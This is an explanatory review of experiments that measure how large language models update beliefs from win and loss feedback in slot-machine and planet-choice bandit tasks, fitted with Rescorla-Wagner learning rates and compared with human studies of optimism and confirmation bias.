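# How Large Language Models Update Beliefs from Feedback in Context, and How Task Framing Changes That Learning

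## How a language model learns inside a prompt, and how its belief updates are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. The weights don't change when somebody later types a question, but information in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers, can still change its behaviour. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, the model will usually supply the French. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3.

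Outcomes give a model weaker information than translation examples, which contain the right answer. A prompt may include the results of two slot machines, one that paid and one that did not, and the model must work out which is better. An experimenter can then measure how much each result changes the model's beliefs, and whether a win changes them as much as a loss. The experimenter can also vary the wording, for instance by attributing the earlier plays to another person. Psychologists had already studied these questions in people using small gambling tasks and simple algebra, and the experiments on language models borrow both.

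### A slot-machine prompt

The standard task is a bandit task, after the "one-armed bandit" of the casino. A player chooses repeatedly between options that pay out with fixed but unknown probabilities. A simplified version of the prompt that Schubert and colleagues used would run roughly like this:

> You are in a casino with two slot machines, R and B. Each pays either 0.5 dollars or nothing, and each has its own chance of paying. Earn as much as you can.
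>
> Results so far: Machine B, 0.5 dollars. Machine R, nothing. Machine B, 0.5 dollars.
>
> The machine you play next is Machine …

The model completes the sentence with the letter of a machine. A program then draws a win or a loss using that machine's hidden probability, adds the result to the list as a new line, and sends the whole prompt again. The model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so if its choices shift towards the machine that has paid more, the list caused the shift.

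In the full version, the model made 96 choices per run, visiting each of four casinos 24 times in random order. The researchers labelled the machines with random letters, excluding U and I because those letters have other meanings, and shuffled the order in which the question named the two machines. Without this randomization, a model biased toward the letter B or the first option might have appeared to learn. The researchers also set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model returned its most probable answer each time.

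Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, used a story about space exploration instead of a casino. In each of 100 rounds, the model played an explorer who chose to fly to Planet X or Planet Y in search of gold coins. They accepted a single character as the answer and scored anything other than X or Y as a failed trip.

### Two meanings of "belief"

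Studies of belief updating in language models use "belief" in two ways, and neither implies that a model holds beliefs as a person does.

In bandit experiments, a belief is a value, the reward that the model appears to expect from a machine. Experimenters cannot observe this value directly, so they infer it from the letters the model outputs as its choices. They assume a rule that could have produced those choices, then calculate which values would make the choices most likely. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the assumed rule. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes learning models in psychology as hypotheses about hidden variables that can be observed only through the actions they produce.

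Other studies measure a belief more directly, as a probability. A researcher can ask the model how likely Machine B is to pay and record its answer. Before a language model writes anything, it also computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a researcher with access to these probabilities can record how they change as the prompt grows. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) takes this approach in a setting without slot machines. It treats the probability that a model bases its output on a given type of context as the strength of an association, and uses an equation from animal learning to describe how that strength changes.

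These quantities can differ. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the letter B. This could reflect an estimate that B pays out 95 per cent of the time, or an estimate of 55 per cent for B and 45 per cent for R, combined with a tendency to choose the better option nearly every time. Only a stated chance of payout can be compared directly with the result of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. However, the model's choices may not follow from the stated chance.

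### The learning rule and the choice rule

To get from choices to values, most of these studies use the Rescorla-Wagner model, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 as a theory of conditioning. It has two lines:

δₜ = rₜ − Vₜ(a)

Vₜ₊₁(a) = Vₜ(a) + α · δₜ

Here t is the trial number and a is the option the learner chose. Vₜ(a) is the reward the learner expected from that option, and rₜ is the reward it received. The prediction error δₜ is rₜ minus Vₜ(a), so it is positive when the reward is higher than expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that the learner adds to the old value. The value never changes if α is 0 and becomes the latest reward if α is 1. In this basic form, only the chosen option's value changes.

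A small extension allows good and bad surprises to count differently:

Vₜ₊₁(a) = Vₜ(a) + α⁺ · δₜ if δₜ > 0

Vₜ₊₁(a) = Vₜ(a) + α⁻ · δₜ if δₜ < 0

When α⁺ = α⁻, this is the original model again. When α⁺ is larger, the pattern is called an optimism bias, a term that refers to the two rates and not to cheerful wording. Schubert and colleagues report this bias for Claude-1.2, an early Anthropic model. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the two-rate rule to a task with three options and interprets a larger α⁻ as greater sensitivity to losses or missing rewards.

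Values do not yet give choices. For that the studies add the softmax rule, which turns the values of two options A and B into a probability of picking A:

P(A) = exp(β · Vₜ(A)) / [exp(β · Vₜ(A)) + exp(β · Vₜ(B))]

Here, exp is the exponential function, and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how reliably the learner picks the option with the higher value. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain that the choice is random at β = 0 and that the learner always takes the best option as β grows without limit. If A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.5, the learner picks A with probability 0.57 at β = 1, 0.82 at β = 5 and 0.998 at β = 20.

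This β is a parameter of the fitted model of the learner, separate from the sampling temperature that a user sets on a language model. Some papers invert its scale. *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) divides the values by β, so a higher β there means a more random choice.

### One win and one loss

Take a machine that pays 1 or 0, and a learner who starts out expecting 0.5. The machine wins once and then loses once.

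With a single learning rate of 0.3, the win produces a prediction error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, to 0.65. The loss then produces an error of −0.65, and the value falls by 0.195, to 0.455. If the learner instead has a rate of 0.6 for wins and 0.1 for losses, the same win raises the value by 0.30, to 0.80, and the same loss lowers it by only 0.08, to 0.72.

| Learner | Start | After the win | After the loss |
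|---|---|---|---|
| One rate (0.3) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| Two rates (0.6 for wins, 0.1 for losses) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The one-rate learner ends slightly below its starting point because the loss came last, and a constant rate always gives the latest outcome more weight than the one before. With the loss first, the same learner ends at 0.545. The two-rate learner ends well above 0.5 in either order, at 0.72 in the order shown and 0.78 in the reverse. More play does not remove this overestimate. If a machine wins exactly half the time, the learner's upward and downward steps balance only when its value averages 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86.

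### Why a Bayesian counts wins and losses alike

The last row of the table needs its own explanation, since it supplies the standard of even-handedness. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a spread of probability over the possible answers before any evidence. A uniform prior treats every payout probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After w wins in n plays, this learner's expected payout probability is

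m = (w + 1) / (n + 2)

The learner starts as if it had already seen one win and one loss, so m is 1/2 before any plays. A win raises m to 2/3, and a loss after that lowers it to 2/4.

The formula only counts, and no learning rate appears in it. But one is hiding there. Let the next outcome be r, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It adds r to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, and since w + 1 equals (n + 2) · m, the new estimate is

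[(n + 2) · m + r] / (n + 3) = m + (r − m) / (n + 3)

The right-hand side is the Rescorla-Wagner update with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). The rate is 1/3 for a machine's first outcome, 1/4 for the second and 1/5 for the third, and it is below 0.04 by the twenty-fourth. The outcome r appears only in the prediction error, so the rate is the same for wins and losses.

Ostwald and colleagues prove this equivalence for a task with two buttons whose chances of giving a reward always add up to one. They write the rate as 1/(t + 1), where t is the trial about to begin. At that point the learner is updating on the outcome of trial t − 1, which came after t − 2 earlier outcomes, so the two expressions agree. Every result in their task is evidence about both buttons, but when the machines are independent, as in the casinos, n counts the plays of one machine only.

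A different prior would change the starting estimate and the learning speed, but wins and losses would still have the same learning rate as long as the prior is a Beta distribution. Someone whose prior amounts to three imagined wins and one imagined loss starts at 0.75 and updates at a rate of 1/(n + 5) after either outcome. Starting out optimistic therefore doesn't mean learning at different rates from wins and losses. Plain averaging also treats them alike. In their 2022 simulations, Lefebvre and colleagues include a learner that averages the rewards it has seen. Its rate on trial t is 1/t, so the first result completely replaces the initial guess.

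All this holds when the machines' payout probabilities stay fixed. If they drift, older results become less informative, so a learner should not let its learning rate shrink towards zero.

### From a list of choices to a learning rate

The same example shows how to infer the learning rates from choices. Suppose that after the win and the loss on Machine B, the player must choose between B and an untried Machine R, whose estimated value is still 0.5, and that β is 5. The one-rate learner, with B at 0.455, picks B with probability 0.44. The two-rate learner, with B at 0.72, picks it with probability 0.75. If the player picks B, that choice is about 1.7 times as probable under the two-rate account as under the one-rate account. One such choice is weak evidence, but the ratios multiply over 96 choices.

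Fitting repeats this calculation for many parameter settings. For each setting, a program goes through the player's choices and outcomes in order, updates the values after every outcome, and records the probability that softmax gives to the player's next choice. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. The program keeps the setting with the highest likelihood. Schubert and colleagues instead kept the setting with the highest likelihood after weighting by mild prior assumptions about plausible learning rates and inverse temperatures.

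The initial value is also an assumption. Schubert and colleagues set it to the average reward, whereas Wang and colleagues set it to zero. The choice matters because, with an initial value of zero, a player who receives nothing from an untried machine has a prediction error of zero, so the outcome does not count as bad news in the model.

A model with two learning rates can never fit worse than a model with one, because it contains the simpler model as a special case. Wilson and Collins push the point to the absurd: a "model" with one parameter for every choice would reproduce the record perfectly and explain nothing. The usual remedy is a penalty for each parameter, and the penalty in most of these studies is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

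BIC = k · ln(N) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, N the number of choices, ln the natural logarithm and L the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values. A lower score is better. The one-rate model has two parameters (α and β) and the two-rate model has three. With 96 choices, the extra parameter adds ln(96), or about 4.6 points, so the two-rate model scores better only if it makes the whole record of choices at least roughly ten times as probable as the one-rate model does.

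Schubert and colleagues convert BIC scores into a posterior probability for each model, assuming all the models were equally plausible beforehand. A model's probability is exp(−BIC/2) divided by the sum of the same term over all the models. With two models, a gap of 2 points gives the one with the lower BIC a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 6 gives it 0.95.

Wilson and Collins stress that a comparison ranks only the models included in it, so a figure like 0.95 is less conclusive than it sounds. Their models for bandit tasks include one that tracks the player's recent choices and ignores rewards. The basic comparison between one learning rate and two leaves out any such tendency to repeat choices, and later simulations have examined whether that omission can distort the fitted rates. Wilson and Collins also recommend simulating choices from known parameters and checking that the fit recovers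 those parameters. In their bandit example, the fit recovered the learning rate less accurately when β was outside the range from 1 to 10. A high β makes recovery harder because a player who always chooses the better machine reveals which value is higher but very little about the size of the difference.

### The human experiments behind the designs

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, asked people to choose between abstract symbols, which came in four fixed pairs shown 24 times each. In one pair both symbols won 25 per cent of the time, in another both won 75 per cent, and the other two pairs each set a 25 per cent symbol against a 75 per cent one. A win earned 50 euro cents. A loss earned nothing in the first experiment, which had 50 people, and cost 50 cents in the second, which had 35.

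Participants saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and they learned more from good results than from bad ones. The average learning rates were 0.36 for positive prediction errors and 0.22 for negative ones in the first experiment, and 0.45 and 0.18 in the second. Average BIC in the first experiment fell from 99.4 with one learning rate to 93.6 with two, so the improvement in fit outweighed the penalty for the extra parameter.

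However, the averages combine two different patterns. A single learning rate was enough to describe exactly half of the first group, who learned about equally from better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes (rates of 0.45 and 0.41). The other half had rates of 0.27 and 0.04, so they learned no more from good outcomes than the rest did and almost nothing from bad ones. Their raw choices differed too. When both symbols won only a quarter of the time, this second half picked their favourite on 73 per cent of trials, against 62 per cent for the first half. The two halves did about equally well on the pairs that had a right answer.

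When people see only the outcome of their own choice, good news about the option also confirms that they chose well. The researchers acknowledged that their design could not show whether the good news or the confirmation caused the larger updates.

Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues distinguished between the two in 2020, in four experiments with about a hundred participants. According to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, people gave extra weight to good news only when they had chosen freely, and weighed good and bad news equally when the experimenters imposed the choice. In other trials, which showed the results of both symbols, people learned more from gains on the symbol they had picked and from losses on the one they had passed over, according to Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When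 We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make*. This pattern fits a preference for evidence that one chose correctly, and the team named it choice-confirmation bias. A general preference for good news cannot explain it, because a loss on the rejected symbol is bad news about that symbol. The bias appeared whether rewards were plentiful or scarce. People also learned more slowly from forced choices, so the equal weighting did not come from paying more attention to bad news.

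Schubert and colleagues adapted both designs for language models. They took the four pairs of win probabilities and the 24 repetitions from the 2017 study, replacing the symbols with lettered machines. They took the trials that show both results and the trials with forced choices from the 2020 study, but their forced trials follow the original less closely. The human participants pressed the key themselves, as the computer instructed, whereas Schubert and colleagues told the language model in the prompt that someone else had played the machine.

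## Repeated-choice experiments on learning from wins and losses

In the simplest version of the casino task, the prompt lists only the results of machines that the model has played. Schubert and colleagues ran Claude-1.2 through this version 50 times. As in the 2017 human study, the machines were equally good in two of the four casinos, and in each of the other two, one machine was better than the other.

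The model learned from the list. Its regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best machine, fell from 0.09 on the first trial to 0.05 on the last, averaged over all runs and casinos. Regret is always zero in casinos with two equal machines, so the fall in the other two casinos was about twice as large. People in the 2017 study had improved by a similar amount.

The researchers report that two decisions about the prompt were crucial for beating chance in all their tasks. One was to use the gambling story, which let them state the possible rewards and explain that payouts were random. The other was to leave out five letters as machine labels, because Claude-1.2 favoured machines labelled U or I and avoided those labelled X, Y or Z.

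### The learning rates of Claude-1.2

Schubert and colleagues fitted the one-rate and two-rate models to each run separately. The two-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.94. Its average learning rate was 0.86 for positive prediction errors and 0.08 for negative ones, a ratio of almost eleven to one. The ratio in the first experiment of the 2017 study was less than two to one.

The estimated value of a machine rises much faster after a win than it falls after a loss. For example, if the estimate starts at 0.25 dollars, halfway between a loss (0 dollars) and a win (0.5 dollars), one win raises it by 0.86 × 0.25, to 0.465 dollars. Each loss after that lowers it by 8 per cent, so it takes eight losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 0.25 dollars.

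Over many plays, the upward and downward steps balance at an average value of

payoff × p · α⁺ / [p · α⁺ + (1 − p) · α⁻]

where p is the machine's chance of paying. With the rates fitted to Claude-1.2, a machine that pays a quarter of the time settles at about 0.39 dollars, although it is worth 0.125. A machine that pays three-quarters of the time settles at about 0.485, against a true worth of 0.375. Both estimates are too high, and the gap between them is less than half of what it should be. But the better machine still ranks first, which is why a learner with such unequal rates can still reduce its regret.

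These rates describe the model's choices, and Schubert and colleagues caution that some other process in the model could produce the same pattern. One possibility is a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

### Seven more models and six more formats

The researchers repeated the task with Claude-2.1, Claude-3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta. All seven had a significantly higher learning rate for positive than for negative prediction errors. With Claude-1.2, they also tried casinos with two, three or four machines, and payoffs of either 1 and 0 dollars or 0.5 and −0.5 dollars. The asymmetry appeared in all six combinations, so it did not depend on having only two options or on a loss paying zero rather than a negative amount.

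The Llama-2 versions came in two sizes, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, and Meta released each size as a base model and a chat model. Meta trained the chat models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Schubert and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the difference between the two learning rates:

α⁺ − α⁻ = constant + 0.2108 · RLHF − 0.0043 · size

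RLHF is coded as 1 for a chat model and 0 for a base model, and size is in billions of weights. Human-feedback training was associated with an increase of about 0.21 in the difference, and going from 7 to 70 billion weights with a decrease of about 0.27 (63 × 0.0043).

Both coefficients have p-values below 0.001 because the same four models were run many times. The p-values show that these four models differ reliably from one another, but they provide very little evidence about other models. With only two sizes, the data can't show whether the asymmetry shrinks steadily as models get larger. The equation also assumes that human-feedback training (RLHF) has the same effect on small and large models. Meta also trained the chat models on example dialogues, so the RLHF coefficient includes the effect of every difference between a chat model and its base model. Schubert and colleagues warn against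 extending the result to GPT-4 or Claude.

All eight models date from 2023 or early 2024, and their developers have since retired or replaced them. Later studies used newer models, but most also changed the task or the learning rule, so few are direct replications.

### Models that settle on one option

In the space-exploration task, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek, with 200 runs of 100 rounds for each model and condition. In one condition, both planets yielded gold 25 per cent of the time. In the other, Planet X yielded gold 75 per cent of the time and Planet Y 25 per cent. The researchers repeated both conditions under four sampling settings, from a temperature of 0 to 2, where a model's answers vary widely.

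When the planets were equal, no strategy could beat any other, and every model found gold about 25 times in 100. On average, the models leaned only moderately towards either planet. DeepSeek chose each planet half the time at one intermediate setting, while Gemini-2.5, which had the strongest tilt towards X, chose it 61 per cent of the time at temperature 0. Individual runs were far more lopsided. At temperature 0, DeepSeek chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 97 per cent of its runs, as did Gemini-2.5 in 95 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 90 per cent. An average near one half could therefore combine runs that mostly chose X with runs that mostly chose Y.

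The models rarely switched planets after a loss, meaning a choice that earned no reward. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 switched after 9 per cent of losses. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3 per cent, or roughly two switches in a run with about 75 losses.

When X was better, the models chose it at least 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0. Their best totals were 73 or 74 wins, while always choosing X would win 75 on average. These results overstate how well the models learned. They nearly always chose X first, even when the planets were equal, and X was always the better planet in the unequal condition, so their initial preference happened to be right. Schubert and colleagues had shuffled letters and positions to prevent this.

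Raising the temperature did not produce sensible exploration. At a temperature of 2, Gemini-2.5 fell from 74 wins to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 per cent of the total, too few to explain 24 fewer wins in a hundred rounds. The model also switched after half its losses and a third of its wins, which probably explains more of the fall.

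Wang and colleagues fitted the choices with a model that had one learning rate and an inverse temperature. The typical learning rates were low, from 0.09 to 0.22 when the planets were equal and from 0.17 to 0.33 when they were not. The inverse temperature was almost exactly 5 in nearly every condition. Since 5 was the highest value the fit allowed, the choices may have been even more deterministic than that value suggests. The researchers interpret the near-ceiling values as a real feature of the language models, but add that a fit with a separate tendency to repeat choices might show them to be an artefact.

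These results resemble those for Claude-1.2 but do not replicate them. A low learning rate for losses would make a model rarely switch after a loss. But a fit with a single learning rate cannot show whether the models learned more from wins, because it would also give one rate for a learner whose two rates were 0.86 and 0.08.

### When the better option changes

Ignoring losses does a player little harm while the better option stays the same. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) changed which option was better during the task and fitted separate learning rates for wins and losses. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 200 runs of 250 trials for each model and schedule.

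The player again chose between two planets, now labelled E and V, and each choice won or lost 100 coins. The task moved between three hidden states. In one, E won 80 per cent of the time and V won 20 per cent. In another, these chances were reversed, and in the third, both planets won half the time. The state changed once the player had chosen the better planet in at least 7 of the last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if that never happened. In the 50/50 state, the planet that had been worse before counted as the better one. Under a fixed schedule, the states followed a cycle. Under a random schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times.

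All three models repeated a choice after more than 93 per cent of wins. They differed in what they did after a loss:

| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Two-rate fit: α⁺ / α⁻ | Fit that also updates the other planet: α⁺ / α⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 0.42 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.14 |
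| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.09 |
| People | One reference task | 49.5% | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.50 |

Switching as often as people do is not necessarily right, because even the better planet loses a fifth of the time. People won 137 of 250 trials, and Gemini-3, which switched less than half as often after losses, won 136 under the random schedule. The models did worse under the fixed schedule. Choosing at random would win 125 trials on average, but GPT-5.2 won 120 and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 84. A model can do worse than chance partly because the rule for changing states moves the better planet soon after the player has settled on it.

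After a reversal, DeepSeek-V3.2 kept choosing the option it had favoured for about 20 trials in a row under the fixed schedule and 27 under the random one. Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 did so for 7 trials under the fixed schedule and 10 or 11 under the random one, and people did so for about 3. Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictability makes the models more rigid, and were somewhat surprised that regret fell at the same time.

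The study's method of counting persistence may account for part of this. Under the random schedule, the task can go from a state where E is better to the 50/50 state and back again. E is then the correct choice, but the formula still counts staying with it as persistence. This happens in about a quarter of cases under the random schedule and never under the fixed cycle. It would both lengthen the measured persistence and lower the regret.

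The fitted learning rates only partly reproduce the original asymmetry. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned far more from wins than from losses under both schedules. GPT-5.2 also learned more from wins under both, but by a ratio of less than two to one, which is closer to the 2017 human ratio than to Claude-1.2's. Gemini-3 learned equally from wins and losses.

Gemini-3's learning rates for wins and losses are no longer equal under a slightly different learning rule. In the second fit, a win on E also lowers the value of V and a loss on E raises it, by an amount that the researchers estimate from the choices. This suits the task because outside the 50/50 state, one planet is good when the other is bad. With this rule, the same choices give a learning rate for wins about two and a half times the rate for losses. Whether Gemini-3 counts as an asymmetric learner therefore depends on what the researcher assumes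 it infers about the planet it did not visit.

The rate for wins is also hard to separate from the inverse temperature. Suppose both planets start at a value of zero and the first choice wins, which the fit codes as +1. Under the simpler rule, the probability of repeating that choice is

1 / [1 + exp(−β · α⁺)]

Only the product of the learning rate and β matters here. A learning rate of 0.25 with a β of 8 gives the same probability, 0.88, as a learning rate of 0.5 with a β of 4. Later choices help separate the two, but the fitted learning rate can come out higher when a model nearly always repeats a winning choice. Wang and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare players under the same rule, and advise against reading them as psychological constants.

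### Tasks in which losses had a large effect

In other experiments, language models reacted strongly to bad results. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which models and people learned the correct response to each stimulus, until a hidden context switched without warning. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero on the first trial after the switch. In sessions where both groups behaved as though they had inferred the switch, accuracy recovered on the next trial, after a single error, to about 80 per cent for the models and above 90 per cent for people. In other sessions, recovery was gradual.

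The size of the initial drop suggests that one error was enough because the players had been answering almost perfectly, which made a mistake a clear sign of change. A loss is much weaker evidence on a planet where players lose 20 per cent of the time anyway, so a sensible player might wait for several more.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared models with people on repeated choices with feedback. In aggregate, both gave too little weight to rare events, but the models, unlike people, were strongly biased towards the latest outcomes. High learning rates produce this kind of bias, but the rates fitted to Claude-1.2 would produce it only for wins, because its learning rate of 0.08 for losses gives the latest loss hardly more weight than the one before.

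Models in *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tried more of the available options when rewards were negative than when they were positive. A learner that expects a reward of about zero from untried options would do the same, because when rewards are negative, every option it has tried looks worse than the ones it hasn't.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison between models and people in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave three psychological tests to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and recruited 120 people for each test. Only the Iowa Gambling Task measures learning from gains and losses in the sense used here. The Cambridge Gambling Task shows the odds before each bet, and in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task players must work out a matching rule that changes.

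In the Iowa task, a player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. Two decks offer larger rewards, but the player has to learn that their penalties make them worse in the long run. All five models did better than the human participants, and four of them improved faster.

Li and colleagues modeled the choices with a different learning rule from Rescorla-Wagner. The rule converts each outcome into a subjective value, multiplying losses by a loss-aversion parameter, and then uses the result to update the deck's estimated value. Fitted loss aversion was higher in four language models than in people, while GPT-4o did not differ significantly from people. This conflicts with the idea that language models neglect bad results, although the tasks differ in ways that could matter. A penalty in the Iowa task is an explicit charge, whereas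 a loss in the first casino task was a payout of zero.

The study also reports higher learning rates for all five models than for people. These rates are not directly comparable with the low ones that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek, because the two parameters measure different things. In the rule that Li and colleagues used, the value of every deck decays from trial to trial, and a higher learning rate means that more of the old value carries over, so they interpret it as heavier reliance on accumulated outcomes. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a higher learning rate means that old outcomes fade faster.

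### Gathering evidence without rewards

Wang and colleagues accepted only single-character answers in both studies, so the models could not write out any reasoning. This may have contributed to the models' rigidity. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, another set of bandit experiments, reports that models allowed to reason before answering behave more like people, mixing random choices with deliberate tests of options they know little about.

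Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured where reasoning helps. Their task has four buttons that show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, some of which block certain buttons, and then names the button that favours red. Only the final answer counts, so no press is a win or a loss.

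The correct update in this task is itself asymmetric, so a player who changed their estimate by the same amount after either colour would be making a mistake. A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the special one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Starting from one chance in four, one red raises the probability to 37.5 per cent and one green lowers it to about 6 per cent.

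Bayes' rule gives the exact probabilities after every press, so the researchers could split each player's shortfall from the best achievable success rate, 67.8 per cent, into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the same presses the player made. The difference between this rate and the player's own is the loss from poor inference, and the difference between this rate and 67.8 per cent is the loss from choosing uninformative buttons.

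People named the right button in about 61 per cent of games, roughly as often as the best language models. They lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through inference. With extended reasoning, the models lost more through their choice of buttons (5.1 points) than through inference (2.9). Extended reasoning cut the loss from inference by 10.9 points and the loss from button choice by only 3.0 across the eight models tested with and without it.

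Guiomar and colleagues use a memory parameter to measure whether a player gives more weight to early evidence, which they call stubborn, or to late evidence, which they call forgetful. The most successful players weighted all rounds about equally. Extended reasoning moved models towards equal weighting and tended to make them less likely to press the same button again. The stubborn models resemble the ones that stayed on a planet through a string of losses, but stubbornness here concerns the order of the evidence. Guiomar and colleagues did not fit separate rates for good and bad news, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the asymmetry in Claude-1.2.

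### Chance failures and models from late 2026

In October 2026, Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* tested eleven much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The experiment has one choice per prompt and no fitted learning rates, so it is only similar to the casino task. Nakayashiki published the plan and the analysis code before collecting the main data.

Each of 256 scenarios described a routine job and two tools that could do it. A log listed each tool's results over at least 180 past runs, with success rates of 80 to 93 per cent for the better tool and 50 to 70 per cent for the worse one. The model first read a transcript of one further run and wrote a lesson from it, as some AI agents do to build a memory. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next job.

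The lesson mattered mostly when the better tool had failed by chance. The models then picked the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool barely increased how often the models picked it. The 0.4 per cent rate is about what Bayes' rule would suggest, because one failure should barely change an estimate based on 180 recorded runs. With a uniform prior, the learning rate for the next outcome is 1/183.

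Bad luck thus changed later choices more than good luck did, the opposite of the pattern in Claude-1.2. The instructions for writing the lessons, taken from an existing memory system, partly explain this. That system uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure, and the failure instruction asks for recovery procedures. When Nakayashiki used the same neutral instruction after both outcomes and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, the 11.6 per cent figure fell to 3.1 per cent.

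In an exploratory analysis, the effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and below 10 percentage points in all the Claude and GPT models. In half of the scenarios, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect averaged 4 points in those scenarios, compared with 18 points in scenarios without that statement, where a failure could have meant that the tool was currently broken.

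## Experiments that show what the other option would have paid

In the first casino task, Claude-1.2 saw only the results of machines it had played, which is called partial feedback. In half of the casinos in their second task, Schubert and colleagues gave the model full feedback by also telling it what the other machine would have paid. Each result in the list then came with a second sentence, such as "On Machine E you would have earned -1.0 point."

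The researchers ran the model 24 times through 16 casinos, with 40 visits to each and a separate prompt for every casino. Each play won or lost one point. In half of the casinos, one machine won 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. In the other half, the rates were 40 and 10 per cent. The researchers told the model in the prompt that only the result from the machine it played would count towards the total.

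By the last trial, average regret was 0.07 with partial feedback and 0.02 with full feedback. The better machine is worth 0.6 points more per play in every casino, so the model was choosing the worse machine about 12 per cent of the time with partial feedback and about 3 per cent with full feedback. People in the matching human experiment did about as well as the model with full feedback.

### Four learning rates that reduce to two

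Two results per trial give two prediction errors, one for the chosen machine (c) and one for the unchosen machine (u). Schubert and colleagues extended the two-rate model so that each machine has its own pair of learning rates:

V(c) rises by αc⁺ · δc if δc > 0, and falls by αc⁻ · |δc| if δc < 0

V(u) rises by αu⁺ · δu if δu > 0, and falls by αu⁻ · |δu| if δu < 0

For the machine it chose, Claude-1.2 again had a higher learning rate for positive prediction errors than for negative ones. For the unchosen machine, its learning rate was higher for negative errors. People showed the same reversal in the 2020 experiments.

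A good result on the chosen machine and a bad result on the unchosen one both favour the choice just made. The researchers therefore merged αc⁺ and αu⁻ into a single confirming rate, and αc⁻ and αu⁺ into a disconfirming rate. Counting the inverse temperature, this model has three parameters instead of five. It had an average posterior probability of 0.93, so the two extra rates rarely improved the fit enough to offset the penalty for adding them. The confirming rate was clearly higher than the disconfirming rate, so Claude-1.2 also showed a confirmation bias.

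Both models in that comparison allow a confirmation bias, so the figure of 0.93 is not evidence against other explanations. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) tested more of these explanations in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, with 20 people who saw the results of both options. The model with separate rates for confirming and disconfirming results fit best, with an average BIC of 155.0 (lower is better), followed by the four-rate model at 162.0. A model with perseveration, a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of their results, scored 165.2. Three simpler models scored between 178 and 181: one with a single rate, one with separate rates for good and bad results, and one with separate rates for chosen and unchosen options. Schubert and colleagues did not test perseveration on Claude-1.2.

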